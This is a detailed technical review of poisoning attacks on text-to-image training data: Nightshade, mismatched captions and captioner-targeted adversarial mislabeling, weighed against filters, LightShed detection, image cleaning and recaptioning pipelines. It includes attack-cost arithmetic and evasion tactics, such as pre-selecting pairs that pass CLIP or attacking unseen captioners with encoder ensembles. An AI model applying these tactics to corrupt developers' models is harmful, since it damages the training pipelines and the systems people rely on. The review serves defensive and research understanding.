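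$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of flagged poisons, $FN$ the number of missed poisons, $FP$ the number of flagged clean pairs and $TN$ the number of clean pairs that pass. Moving a filter's threshold trades missed poisons for false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate that goes with it.

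### Filters based on captions, loss and gradients

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against 300 poisons per concept. They assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the surrogate model the attacker used to compute the perturbations. They measured recall at a 10% false positive rate for three of the filters.

The alignment filter flags the pairs with the lowest alignment scores, a method also used to build LAION-5B. The loss filter runs each pair through a clean, already trained diffusion model and flags the pairs with the largest error. The gradient filter calculates how each pair would change the model's weights, then flags outliers using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the data.

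| Filter | Poison | Recall | Reported precision | Poisons left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | Mismatched pairs | 89% | 91% | 33 |
| Alignment score | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | 159 |
| Training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | 159 |
| Gradient | Nightshade | Under 32% | Not reported | More than 204 |

Thirty-three mismatched pairs are far too few for the simple attack to work, but 159 Nightshade poisons are still enough, so filtering did little to stop Nightshade. Removing everything the alignment filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%, and the loss filter lowered it by less than 5%.

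An attacker who expects an alignment filter can add more poisons to compensate. They would need about 9,100 mismatched pairs for 1,000 to survive the filter (1,000 / 0.11), but only about 190 Nightshade poisons for 100 to survive (100 / 0.53). The filter thus raises the number of mismatched pairs needed per Nightshade poison from 10 to almost 50.

However, the attacker can also run CLIP. They could easily assemble 9,100 mismatched pairs, score them all and publish only the 1,000 with the highest scores. Shan and colleagues did not test this kind of selection. The selected pairs might be weaker poisons, because a cat picture that scores well with a caption about a dog may show other things the caption mentions. The developer might also use a different alignment model or a stricter threshold.

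The alignment filter caught a surprisingly high 47% of the Nightshade poisons. If the perturbation did not affect CLIP, a picture of a dog with a true caption should fail about as often as any clean pair, which is 10% of the time. Either the perturbation does affect CLIP's image encoder somewhat, or these pictures fitted their captions poorly from the start. The researchers cropped the pictures to squares, which can cut off things the captions mention. Running the filter on the same cropped pictures without the perturbation would show which explanation is right.

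According to Shan and colleagues, the filter had limited success because CLIP's encoder is trained to focus on high-level content, while a diffusion model's encoder has to keep fine detail. They suggest that a developer could build a custom alignment model that responds to the perturbation as the diffusion model does, but they leave this to future work.

The loss filter works on the latent, so it doesn't have CLIP's blind spot. If a perturbation made an image's latent match its anchor's exactly, the image would produce the same loss as the unaltered anchor with the same caption. So if the filter uses the right encoder, an attacker can adjust the perturbation to evade it only by moving the latent less, which weakens the poison.

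The filter still missed more than half of the poisons because clean web data contains many odd pairs that also produce a high loss. Chance also contributes, since the loss for a single pair depends on the randomly drawn noise and timestep. Averaging over many draws would give steadier scores but take more computing time.

Combining the alignment and loss filters would help somewhat. If their errors were independent, $0.53^2 \times 300 \approx 84$ poisons would remain, and the filters would flag up to 19% of clean pairs. Those 84 poisons are still more than the 50 that had a strong effect in the main Nightshade experiments.

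The gradient filter may have been poorly suited to Nightshade because it flags pairs that differ from the rest of the data, whereas Nightshade's poisons should have gradients that resemble one another. Searching for groups of unusually similar gradients among pairs whose captions share a word might work better.

A developer could also encode and decode each picture with the diffusion model's autoencoder and flag the ones that change. If a perturbed picture of a dog has the latent of a cat, decoding that latent should produce something like a cat. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes IMPRESS, a cleaning method that uses a related idea. It searches for a picture close to the protected one that the autoencoder reproduces consistently. IMPRESS partly removes perturbations like Glaze's, although other researchers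 dispute how well it works in practice.

### What a 10% false positive rate costs

The precision figures in the table are much higher than a developer could expect on real data. Precision depends on the share of poisons in the data, here $\pi$, as well as on the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

A recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 10% give a precision of 91% only if about 53% of the tested pairs are poisons. The same calculation gives a poison share of 27% for the alignment test on Nightshade and 37% for the loss test. These different shares exaggerate the gap in precision between the two poisons, so recall is the fairer comparison. In a test set with 53% poisons, the alignment test's precision on Nightshade would have been 84% rather than 63%.

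Now suppose that a developer has 1 million pairs and 300 of them are poisons. A 10% false positive rate means flagging about 100,000 good pairs. For mismatched pairs, precision is

$$\frac{267}{267+100{,}000}\approx 0.27\%$$

The filter catches 141 Nightshade poisons, with a precision of about 0.14%. The developer would discard about 375 good pairs for every mismatched pair caught and about 710 for every Nightshade poison caught.

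The harm from discarding good pairs depends on which ones the filter removes. An alignment filter removes those with the worst-fitting captions, and many developers would accept losing a tenth of their data that way. A loss filter is riskier because it removes unusual pictures, which Shan and colleagues say help a model learn to draw borderline cases.

The clean pairs in the alignment test came from LAION, so they had already passed LAION's filter. If both thresholds use the same CLIP model, one that rejects another 10% of these pairs is stricter than LAION's. LAION's threshold might therefore let through more than 33 of the 300 mismatched pairs.

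### Counting captions

A developer can also watch for a sudden increase in captions about one concept. This test uses only the captions, so it works equally well on both poisons when the number of poisoned samples is the same.

To see how much concept frequencies vary without an attack, Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, over 19.2% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisons to the data for the model trained from scratch changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the targeted concepts. A detector that flags changes above 30% would therefore miss most attacks and wrongly flag about a fifth of clean concepts.

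A single limit for all concepts makes the test weaker than it could be. If a sample contains about $n$ pairs for a concept, the relative difference between two independent samples has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{2/n}$. This is 30% for a concept with 22 pairs but 3% for one with 2,260, the average number of related clean pairs for the model trained from scratch. Adding 300 poisons to 2,260 pairs increases the count by 13%, more than four times the standard deviation. A developer who set a separate limit for each concept could notice this increase.

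Detection is difficult because real frequencies also change for other reasons. Shan and colleagues point to news, trends and the country where the data comes from, any of which could easily shift a concept's frequency by 13%.

Nightshade has an advantage in this test because it needs fewer samples. A thousand mismatched pairs would increase the 2,260 related pairs by 44%, whereas 100 Nightshade poisons would increase them by only 4%. Neither attack would be well hidden in a small update. If 100,000 new pairs include about 160 related to the targeted concept, 100 Nightshade poisons would increase that number by more than 60%, and 1,000 mismatched pairs would multiply it by more than seven. The developer would also know from an alarm which word to investigate, and would have a few hundred pairs to check instead of the whole collection.

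### What people notice

Anyone who sees a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog can spot the error, but few people see the two together. Visitors to a web page seldom see ALT text, and developers have too many pairs to check by hand. Checking 1 million pairs at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. If 300 of those pairs were poisons, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 26% chance of including at least one.

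Checking the image-caption pairs for one word at a time is more effective. If 300 mismatched pairs are mixed with 2,260 clean ones, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one poison and includes a little over two on average. But a reviewer who is used to careless web captions might dismiss two wrong pictures as ordinary errors, unless both show the same wrong subject, such as cats.

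There is little evidence that people fail to notice optimized poisons. Shan and colleagues describe the poisoned images as visually identical to the originals, and support this with examples and the LPIPS budget. Their 185 participants rated images generated by the models, not the poisons. The closest evidence is a survey of artists about Glaze, but it asked whether they found a different perturbation acceptable. Martin and colleagues assume that people can't see the perturbations. No published study appears to have asked people to pick out Nightshade images from a mixture of altered and clean ones.

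In such a study, participants should see each picture without its original, because a reviewer of training data has only the altered copy and could mistake a faint texture for compression damage. An artist who can compare the two versions may object to the same texture. The result would probably also depend on the picture. Martin and colleagues note that highly textured artworks hide perturbations better than those with flat shading.

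### LightShed

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer has access to Nightshade, but none of their filters was trained on its output. Because the tool is public, a developer can generate as many examples as they like. *LightShed* uses such examples to detect the perturbation and remove it.

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer trains an autoencoder to take a picture and output only the perturbation. The developer first runs clean pictures through the protection tool to get matching clean and altered versions, then trains the autoencoder on them. For a clean picture, the output should be nearly blank.

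Martin and colleagues describe the next steps. The program calculates the Shannon entropy of the output $\hat\delta$, a measure of how varied its values are:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the output that has the $i$-th possible value. A blank output has only one value, so its entropy is zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold of about 0.07, the program flags the picture. To clean it, the program subtracts the estimated perturbation:

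$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

On Nightshade images, LightShed had a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%. The true negative rate is the share of clean pictures that pass, so the test produced no false positives. (The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, calls the 99.98% figure accuracy, but it describes only the poisoned pictures.)

At that rate, one poison in 5,000 gets through. An attacker who wanted 100 to get through would have to make 500,000, which would take one graphics card about a year and a half at 94 seconds each.

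Even if a test on 10,000 clean pictures produced no false alarms, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.03%. In a collection of 1 million, that would mean 300 clean pictures flagged by mistake, far fewer than the alignment filter's 100,000.

Nightshade poisons are much harder to detect than mismatched pairs with an alignment filter alone, but LightShed reverses this ranking. If the developer runs both, almost no Nightshade poisons remain, while 33 of the 300 mismatched pairs do, because their pictures contain no perturbation for LightShed to find. Removing the perturbation from a Nightshade poison also leaves a correctly captioned picture of a dog that the developer can train on, whereas a mismatched pair needs a new caption first.

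These results apply to poisons from a tool the developer has. According to the LightShed project page, the method identifies known techniques and learns from publicly available examples. An attacker who computes perturbations with private code, or changes Nightshade's settings, provides no such examples. The researchers found that a single LightShed model can recognize several tools' perturbations, but it may not recognize a new tool's. LightShed's creators also share the code only on request and only for research.

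LightShed did much worse in a test on Mist. Pleimling and colleagues protected pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them with a model from LightShed's creators, and used them in groups of five for textual inversion. In over 85% of comparisons, participants preferred images generated from pictures that had never been protected, and the researchers conclude that LightShed failed to remove Mist. The study had only 15 participants and does not contradict the results on Nightshade, but it shows that success against one perturbation may not carry over to another, even when the developer has a model trained for it.

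### What makes the perturbation recognizable

Martin and colleagues investigated why LightShed can detect these perturbations. They made protected versions of nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze, then ran all of them through LightShed. The versions of each picture had similar internal features in LightShed, but the Nightshade version was distinguishable from the clean one. The difference was clearest in the second and third layers of LightShed's encoder and mostly disappeared in deeper layers. These are LightShed's own features, so they don't show how far the perturbation moves a picture's latent in a diffusion model.

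The researchers also used a Fourier transform to split pictures into coarse and fine patterns. In their example of a shaded cube, Nightshade strengthened both the coarsest and the finest patterns. Across their examples, the added energy followed the directions of the picture's own edges and shading, whereas random noise would have spread evenly in all directions. A perturbation that follows the picture this way is hard to see, but an autoencoder can learn its regularities.

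The paper's 93.8% detection rate for Nightshade seems to conflict with LightShed's 99.98%, but the 93.8% appears to come from a different kind of image. The researchers made 288 artificial test images by overlaying six types of noise on one clean picture, using six masks and eight strengths for each type. Each type of noise therefore appeared in 48 images, and detecting 45 of them would be a rate of 93.8%. The paper presents this as the rate for Nightshade-protected pictures, but it is consistent with a test on masked copies of Nightshade's pattern, many of them weakened.

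The artificial images are more useful for finding LightShed's weak points. Across all types of noise, LightShed flagged only 31% of images at the lowest strength, compared with 72% at medium strengths. An attacker could thus hide a poison by weakening the perturbation, but the weaker perturbation would move the latent less, so the attacker would need more poisons.

LightShed never flagged random noise that the researchers had enlarged fourfold to make it coarser. They explain that such noise is unlike anything in LightShed's training data. But random noise doesn't poison a model, and no one appears to have tested whether an attacker could compute a coarse perturbation that escapes LightShed and gives a dog image the features of a cat.

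LightShed flagged 77% of images with ordinary random noise added, so it might also flag grainy photographs. Its perfect true negative rate would not rule this out if the test set contained few such photographs. But the added noise may have been much stronger than normal grain. Applying Glaze after Nightshade made the pattern easier to find, with a detection rate of 100%, so artists who use both tools for extra protection may make their pictures easier to detect.

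### Removal with ordinary image models

A developer may not need a specialized tool to remove a perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues took pictures protected by six schemes, including watermarks and a defense against face manipulation, and gave them to existing image-to-image models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". These models generate a new version of a picture according to the prompt. Open models such as FLUX do this by adding some noise to the picture's latent and then removing it. The researchers did not test Nightshade or Glaze.

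Mist was the most similar scheme in the study. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 protected paintings by Van Gogh and used CLIP to predict the artist of the generated images. Van Gogh was among the top three predictions for only 1.3% of images. This rose to 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a method designed for such protections, and to 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX. However, the style had returned only in part, since Van Gogh was the top prediction for just 4.1% of images after cleaning with FLUX.

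OpenAI's GPT-4o did better in the test with cats. Participants judged that over 80% of the images made from pictures it had cleaned fit the subject better than images made from never-protected pictures.

Cleaning might work less well on Nightshade if the cleaning model uses the same encoder that the perturbation targets. A shared encoder may be why one cleaning method strengthened the encoder attack on SDXL in tests by Styborski and colleagues. A cleaning model with a different encoder, such as FLUX, might avoid this problem, but that would need to be tested on Nightshade images.

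Cleaning 1 million pictures at two seconds each would also take 23 days on one graphics card. The process changes unpoisoned pictures too, and in a watermark test GPT-4o produced a slightly different picture of the same subject. A developer would therefore have reason to clean only flagged pictures, which again requires a detector. Cleaning does not fix mismatched pairs, because a miscaptioned photograph of a cat still shows a cat afterward.

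Designers of perturbations can try to plan for such cleaning. Pleimling and colleagues included the cleaning model when computing two protections, but one survived cleaning in only about 17% of images and the other in none. They suggest that coarse patterns are more promising. VINE, a watermark made of such patterns, remained detectable in 88% of images after cleaning with FLUX. But cropping away 0.7% of each image reduced this to 7%, because much of the watermark lay along the edges.

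### Whether a detectable poison still deters

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent against training on artists' work without permission, and their paper already contains an answer to detectors like LightShed. If a developer detects and excludes the poisoned images, the artists have achieved their aim, because the perturbation has worked as a "do-not-train" label. Detection also makes unauthorized scraping more expensive, because any detector has to process millions or billions of images.

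This argument depends on developers discarding the pictures they flag. LightShed lets them clean the pictures and train on them anyway, so the only deterrents left are the effort of cleaning and the risk of missing some poisons. Its creators say they want to warn artists about this weakness and encourage better tools.

A developer can also keep downloaded pictures and run a better detector on them years later. Pleimling and colleagues point out that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, since they can't change copies that others have already downloaded. The exception to the developer's advantage is a model that trained on the poisons before a detector existed. Shan and colleagues argue that its developer has few options besides going back to an older version.

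An attacker who wants to corrupt the word "dog" gains nothing from deterrence, so a poison that the developer discards is as useless to the attacker as one the developer cleans.

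## What real training pipelines do to each poison

The Nightshade experiments mostly paired pictures with their original web captions. Developers of newer models rarely rely on those captions alone. They use a captioner, a vision-language model that describes each scraped picture, and train on its descriptions. A mismatched-caption poison depends entirely on its false caption, so recaptioning can make it ineffective even if the developer isn't trying to defend against poisoning.

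### Who writes the captions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models released between October 2022 and October 2024. They found no information about the captions of three: SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Of the other ten, the two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, relied on web captions, and the eight from DALL-E 3 onward used machine-written ones. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, and the other developers used captioners that anyone can download. Nine of the ten models with documented captions trained on pictures from the internet, so an outsider could still supply pictures but had much less control over the captions when a machine wrote them.

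Later technical reports show the same practice. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes machine captioning as an industry standard. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) all include a captioning stage, and *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) adopts HunyuanImage's approach for a collection that began with over 10 billion raw pairs. Developers use machine captions for quality and cost, not security. According to *MONET* (2026), which presents an open training dataset, richer captions make better models, and having people write them for hundreds of millions of pictures would be too expensive.

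Some developers keep the web captions as well. *Imagen 3* (2024) describes a Google model whose training pictures each have an original caption, such as the ALT text, alongside captions written by Gemini models. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team divides its data into three parts: one with web captions, one with machine-written captions and one that combines the two. The team keeps web captions because they are short, like many users' prompts, and because they contain names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioner doesn't always recognize.

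These documents cover only developers who publish their methods. A company that keeps its pipeline secret may handle captions differently.

### What happens to a false caption

A mismatched pair becomes harmless if the developer replaces its web caption with a machine-generated one. The captioning model describes a picture of a cat as a cat, so the pair becomes a correct training example. Wu and colleagues infer this from how the pipeline works and did not recaption any mismatched pairs to test it.

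Captioners make mistakes, but rarely the kind an attacker needs. For *GPIC* (2026), another open image collection, people checked and corrected captions that Qwen3-VL models had written for 1,520 pictures. Common errors involved counting and spatial relations. A caption that puts two cats on the wrong side of a sofa still calls them cats, so it doesn't teach the model to confuse cats with dogs.

Many pipelines also screen the web caption first. *Z-Image* (2025) calculates an alignment score for each picture and its ALT text, discards the low-scoring pairs, and then writes new captions for every picture it keeps. A mismatched pair that passes the filter loses its false caption when the picture is recaptioned.

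The attack can still work where web captions survive. Suppose training uses the web caption in a fraction $q$ of the passes over a picture, and an alignment filter lets 11% of mismatched pairs through, as in the test by Shan and colleagues. An attacker who needs the effect of 1,000 mismatched pairs then has to get

$$n=\frac{1{,}000}{0.11\,q}$$

into the collection. That is about 18,000 pairs if training uses the web caption half the time and about 91,000 if it does so a tenth of the time. Neither Google nor the Qwen Team gives the share. The Qwen Team also runs two alignment models on its web captions instead of one, which should remove more poisons.

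Combined captions are harder to predict. If the web caption mentions a dog and the captioner detects a cat, the combined caption could mention either animal or both. The Qwen Team doesn't explain how it resolves such conflicts.

Rare names are more vulnerable to mismatched captions than common words like "dog". The Qwen Team relies on web captions for names its captioner doesn't recognize, and an alignment model may not recognize them either. An attacker who puts an obscure cartoon character's name on pictures of a different character is therefore more likely to succeed than one who mislabels pictures of dogs.

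### What happens to an optimized poison

An optimized poison already has a true caption, so a captioner that recognizes the dog in the picture replaces it with another true caption. Shan and colleagues tested this by replacing every caption in a poisoned dataset with one written by BLIP, an early captioning model, and training on the result. Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points on both the model they trained from scratch and SDXL.

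Part of the reason is that the new caption doesn't have to contain the exact word. BLIP's captions often named the poisoned concept or a related one, and a poison for one word also affects words with similar meanings. In SDXL, 200 Nightshade poisons made 96% of images fail for the targeted word and 94% for the words closest to it in meaning. A poison that BLIP labels "puppy" should therefore still help corrupt "dog".

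The 6-point drop may understate the loss of potency. The test used 300 poisons per concept, and at that dose additional poisons hardly matter. In the experiment on neighboring words, SDXL failed on 85% of images with 100 poisons, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. A fall from 97% to 91% would therefore be equivalent to cutting the number of poisons from 300 to about 150, so recaptioning could have removed up to half of Nightshade's effect per sample. A test with 50 or 100 poisons would be more informative.

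The result also suggests that the attacker's caption selection may not be essential to Nightshade's potency. Recaptioning discards the captions the attacker selected for their closeness to "dog", yet the success rate did not drop sharply. Another possible explanation is that BLIP's own captions were just as focused.

Wu and colleagues cite Nightshade as proof that such poisons pass through captioners, but they did not run a new test. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test with a newer captioner. A modern captioner would probably still recognize the dog, because the perturbation targets a different encoder and people can still recognize it. But the rest of the caption might change in ways that weaken the poison.

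One difference is caption length, which ranges from about 30 to 1,000 words in HunyuanImage. A long description of the lawn, the light and the collar gives the model many words besides "dog" to associate with the cat's features. But correct dog pictures get equally long captions, so the length may not weaken the poison relative to them. *Z-Image* also uses tags and short phrases for each picture, and a tag such as "dog" is ideal for an attacker because it contains only the targeted word.

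Newer captioners may also mention the perturbation. The Qwen Team prompts its captioner to mention watermarks and anything that affects viewing, such as a QR code. If the captioner described a faint pattern over the dog, the model could associate the cat's features mostly with the pattern rather than with the word "dog".

Recaptioning could also make an optimized poison miss its target if the target is a name the captioner doesn't know. An artist might perturb a painting so that a model learns the wrong style for their name. A captioner that doesn't recognize the artist would write something like "a fantasy painting of a dragon", and the poison would damage what the model learns about those words instead of protecting the artist's name.

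### Resizing and new encoders

A perturbation has to reach the diffusion model's encoder intact, and real pipelines process pictures before encoding them. Qwen-Image, Z-Image and the model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) all begin training at about 256×256 pixels. Shan and colleagues computed their perturbations at 512×512. Shrinking such a picture to 256×256 merges every four pixels into one, which blurs fine patterns. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of Nightshade's effect survives this. Mismatched-caption poisons don't rely on fine patterns, since an unaltered picture of a cat still shows a cat after shrinking.

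Later training stages use higher resolutions but stricter filters. The Qwen Team removes pictures with overly complex textures, which it associates with noise, and the Z-Image team scores pictures for excessive noise and compression damage. These filters might catch some perturbations by accident. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a model that trains on pictures at their native resolution, which would avoid shrinking any perturbations.

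The encoders have changed as well. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a new one that compresses pictures by a factor of 16 per side instead of 8. Mage-Flow's encoder also has a new design, but its developers trained it to produce latents that match those of FLUX.2. When they swapped the two autoencoders, the models scored about the same on benchmarks. A poison made for FLUX.2 might still fail on Mage-Flow, because the benchmarks only show that the encoders agree on ordinary pictures, and a perturbation exploits the flaws of one particular encoder.

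Filtering out AI-generated pictures can also remove some mismatched pairs. Google removes such pictures from Imagen 3's training data, and Z-Image's developers trained a classifier to do the same. An attacker who pairs false captions with generated pictures of typical cats, as in the intermediate design between the two recipes, could lose many of those pairs to this filtering. An attacker using Nightshade needs generated pictures only as anchors and publishes altered photographs, which such a classifier may accept.

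### Making the captioner write the false caption

Wu and colleagues designed a third kind of poison, adversarial mislabeling, for pipelines that use captioners. The attacker perturbs a picture of a cat so that the captioner describes a dog, though a person still sees a cat. The developer's own pipeline then creates a mismatched pair by attaching the dog caption to the picture.

With the symbols used here, the objective is

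$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_A+\delta),\,\phi(x_C)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |\delta|<\epsilon$$

where $x_A$ is the picture of a cat, $x_C$ is a picture of a dog, and $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder. The limit $\epsilon$ allows each color value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 255. The formula resembles Nightshade's with the roles reversed: the cat picture gets the features of a dog, and in the captioner's encoder instead of the diffusion model's.

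The attacker needs to know the captioning model, which several developers may share, but not the diffusion model that will train on the resulting image-caption pair.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, using pictures from two datasets. They counted a picture as mislabeled only if the caption named C, did not name A, and fitted the picture of C better than the picture of A. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on the resulting picture-caption pairs and compared these with plain mismatched pairs made from the same kinds of pictures.

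| Dataset | Captioner | Pictures mislabeled | Poisoning success, mislabeled pictures | Poisoning success, plain mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 91% | 95% | 85% |

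The captioners mislabeled 72% of the pictures from LAION-Aesthetics on average and 91% of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket. Wu and colleagues think the second dataset was easier because its pictures are more detailed. Many LAION pictures show one object on a nearly blank background, which leaves little room to hide a perturbation. Changing the captioner's prompt made almost no difference. Five prompts, ranging from a request for very few words to a request for the most detailed caption possible, all produced captions that closely matched the picture of C.

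On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mislabeled pictures corrupted the model slightly more than plain mismatched pairs did in every combination, though sometimes by only a point or two. The difference disappeared on FLUX.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate rose from 58% with 25 samples per concept to 95% with 125, but those samples included only pictures that the captioner had already mislabeled. An attacker who can't check in advance would need about 137 pictures to get 125 mislabeled ones if the captioner mislabels 91% of them, and about 174 if it mislabels 72%. They would also need a training set as small as the one in the experiment.

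### Captioners the attacker has not seen

Captioners other than the one the basic attack targets mislabel fewer than 1% of the pictures. Wu and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on eight open image encoders at once, an approach similar to the one Aghakhani and colleagues used against image classifiers. Without access to the captioners, this version fooled BLIP-3 on 81% of pictures and LLaVA on 73%, but CogVLM on only 19%. The researchers suggest this is because CogVLM's encoder is newer and differs more from the eight they used.

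They also tried two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's mislabeled 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. After an update on pictures the services had mislabeled, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 82% of images for the targeted concepts with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Both services are open to paying customers, so an attacker can check which pictures they mislabel before publishing any.

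These rates are probably higher than an attacker should expect in general, because the researchers used only the four concept pairs on which the basic attack had worked best for this part of the study. The result for CogVLM is also a warning about newer captioners. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-VL, which Qwen-Image's developers used, or the captioner that Z-Image's developers trained themselves.

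### Checking the captions

Adversarial mislabeling produces mismatched pairs, so it shares their weakness. Wu and colleagues compared four filters, each set to discard 5% of clean pairs. The image-quality filter removed 6% of the poisons, the caption-quality filter 1%, the filter for high training loss 45%, and the alignment filter all of them. However, attackers who plan for the alignment filter can evade it.

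An alignment filter must also run after captioning to catch the captioner's mistakes, but in the published pipelines these filters mostly check web captions. The Qwen Team runs its two alignment models on the part of Qwen-Image's data with web captions, and Z-Image's developers score the ALT text before they write new captions. HunyuanImage's developers come closer to the necessary check, since they compare the finished caption with the objects and names that separate programs detect in the picture. That should reveal when the captioner has wrongly identified a dog, provided the perturbation doesn't fool the other programs as well.

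The captions in the experiment had twenty words or fewer, but longer captions are harder to check because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. *MONET* found that CLIP scores agree poorly with people's judgments of long captions, and used a version of CLIP that reads longer texts. A false subject would usually appear early in the caption, though, so an ordinary CLIP filter might still detect it.

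A developer can also try to prevent the mistake by compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning, which reduced mislabeling by the basic attack to zero. The researchers then trained a model on the new captions paired with the original, still perturbed pictures. It failed on 4% of images for the targeted concepts, compared with about 9% for a clean model. With four concepts and ten images for each, that difference means little, but the result supports the idea that a picture of A with a true caption does not harm C.

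Stronger cleaning is slow. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, reduced mislabeling to 1.7% even for attacks designed to survive ordinary defenses. But it took over 26 days to clean 50,000 pictures on one Titan RTX, and at that rate a million would take about a year and a half. It also damaged clean pictures so much that their captions became less accurate, and more than a quarter of the dataset fell below a common alignment threshold. A detector such as LightShed could limit the cleaning to suspicious pictures if it detected the perturbation.

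Using several captioners helps if the developer chooses among their captions at random. With three captioners, this cut mislabeling to 38%, but the poisoned model still failed on 60% of images. Always choosing the caption with the best CLIP score gave no protection against an attacker who had planned for it.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in the first five days after its release in January 2024. Glaze has had almost seven million, according to the University of Chicago Magazine, but its perturbations are not meant to corrupt a base model.

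Downloads do not show how many poisoned pictures are online or how many of those a developer has collected. If 250,000 people each published ten Nightshade pictures, and one in 200 showed a dragon, there would be 12,500 poisons for "dragon", about as many as the 2% rule gives for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic. But the developer would have to collect all of them and use an encoder on which they work.

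*Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that scrapers targeted the artists' platform Cara three times in August 2026, although the platform carries tags asking AI developers not to use its pictures. Such incidents show that some developers or data collectors ignore these requests, but not that they train on poisoned pictures.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly identified a production model damaged by either kind of poison. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online campaign and treats harm to future models as a possibility. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper. Wu and colleagues sent Microsoft and Google examples of their mislabeled pictures, and Microsoft replied that the work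 had no security impact.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no poison has worked. A company has little reason to announce that its model draws cats for "dog", and outsiders can't easily tell poisoning from an ordinary failure. Developers may also repair the damage without learning its cause. The Qwen Team collects failures from tests and user feedback for Qwen-Image-2.0, checks whether the training data lacked examples, and adds more if so. New pictures of dogs would dilute the poison whether or not anyone suspected an attack.

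Finding the poisons themselves would be harder. Z-Image's developers search their collection for data related to a failed prompt or picture and remove the groups that caused the failure. For an optimized poison, a search for "dog" would return both poisoned and clean pictures of dogs, and a search using the wrongly generated cat picture would return clean pictures of cats.

General training on clean data removes a poison only slowly. Shan and colleagues corrupted a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 Nightshade poisons, then updated it with 200,000 random clean pairs. It still failed on 84% of images for the targeted concept. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of pairs, only about 200 of those 200,000 would include it.

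According to Cult of Mac, the Nightshade team aims to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that developers choose to license pictures instead. By that standard, the tool could succeed even if no model ever generated the wrong animal, but no public figures show how much developers have spent to avoid poisons.

Wu and colleagues planned to offer artists a tool called Hemlock, based on adversarial mislabeling. As of November 2026, the home page for Shan and colleagues' tools offered Glaze and Nightshade but did not mention Hemlock.
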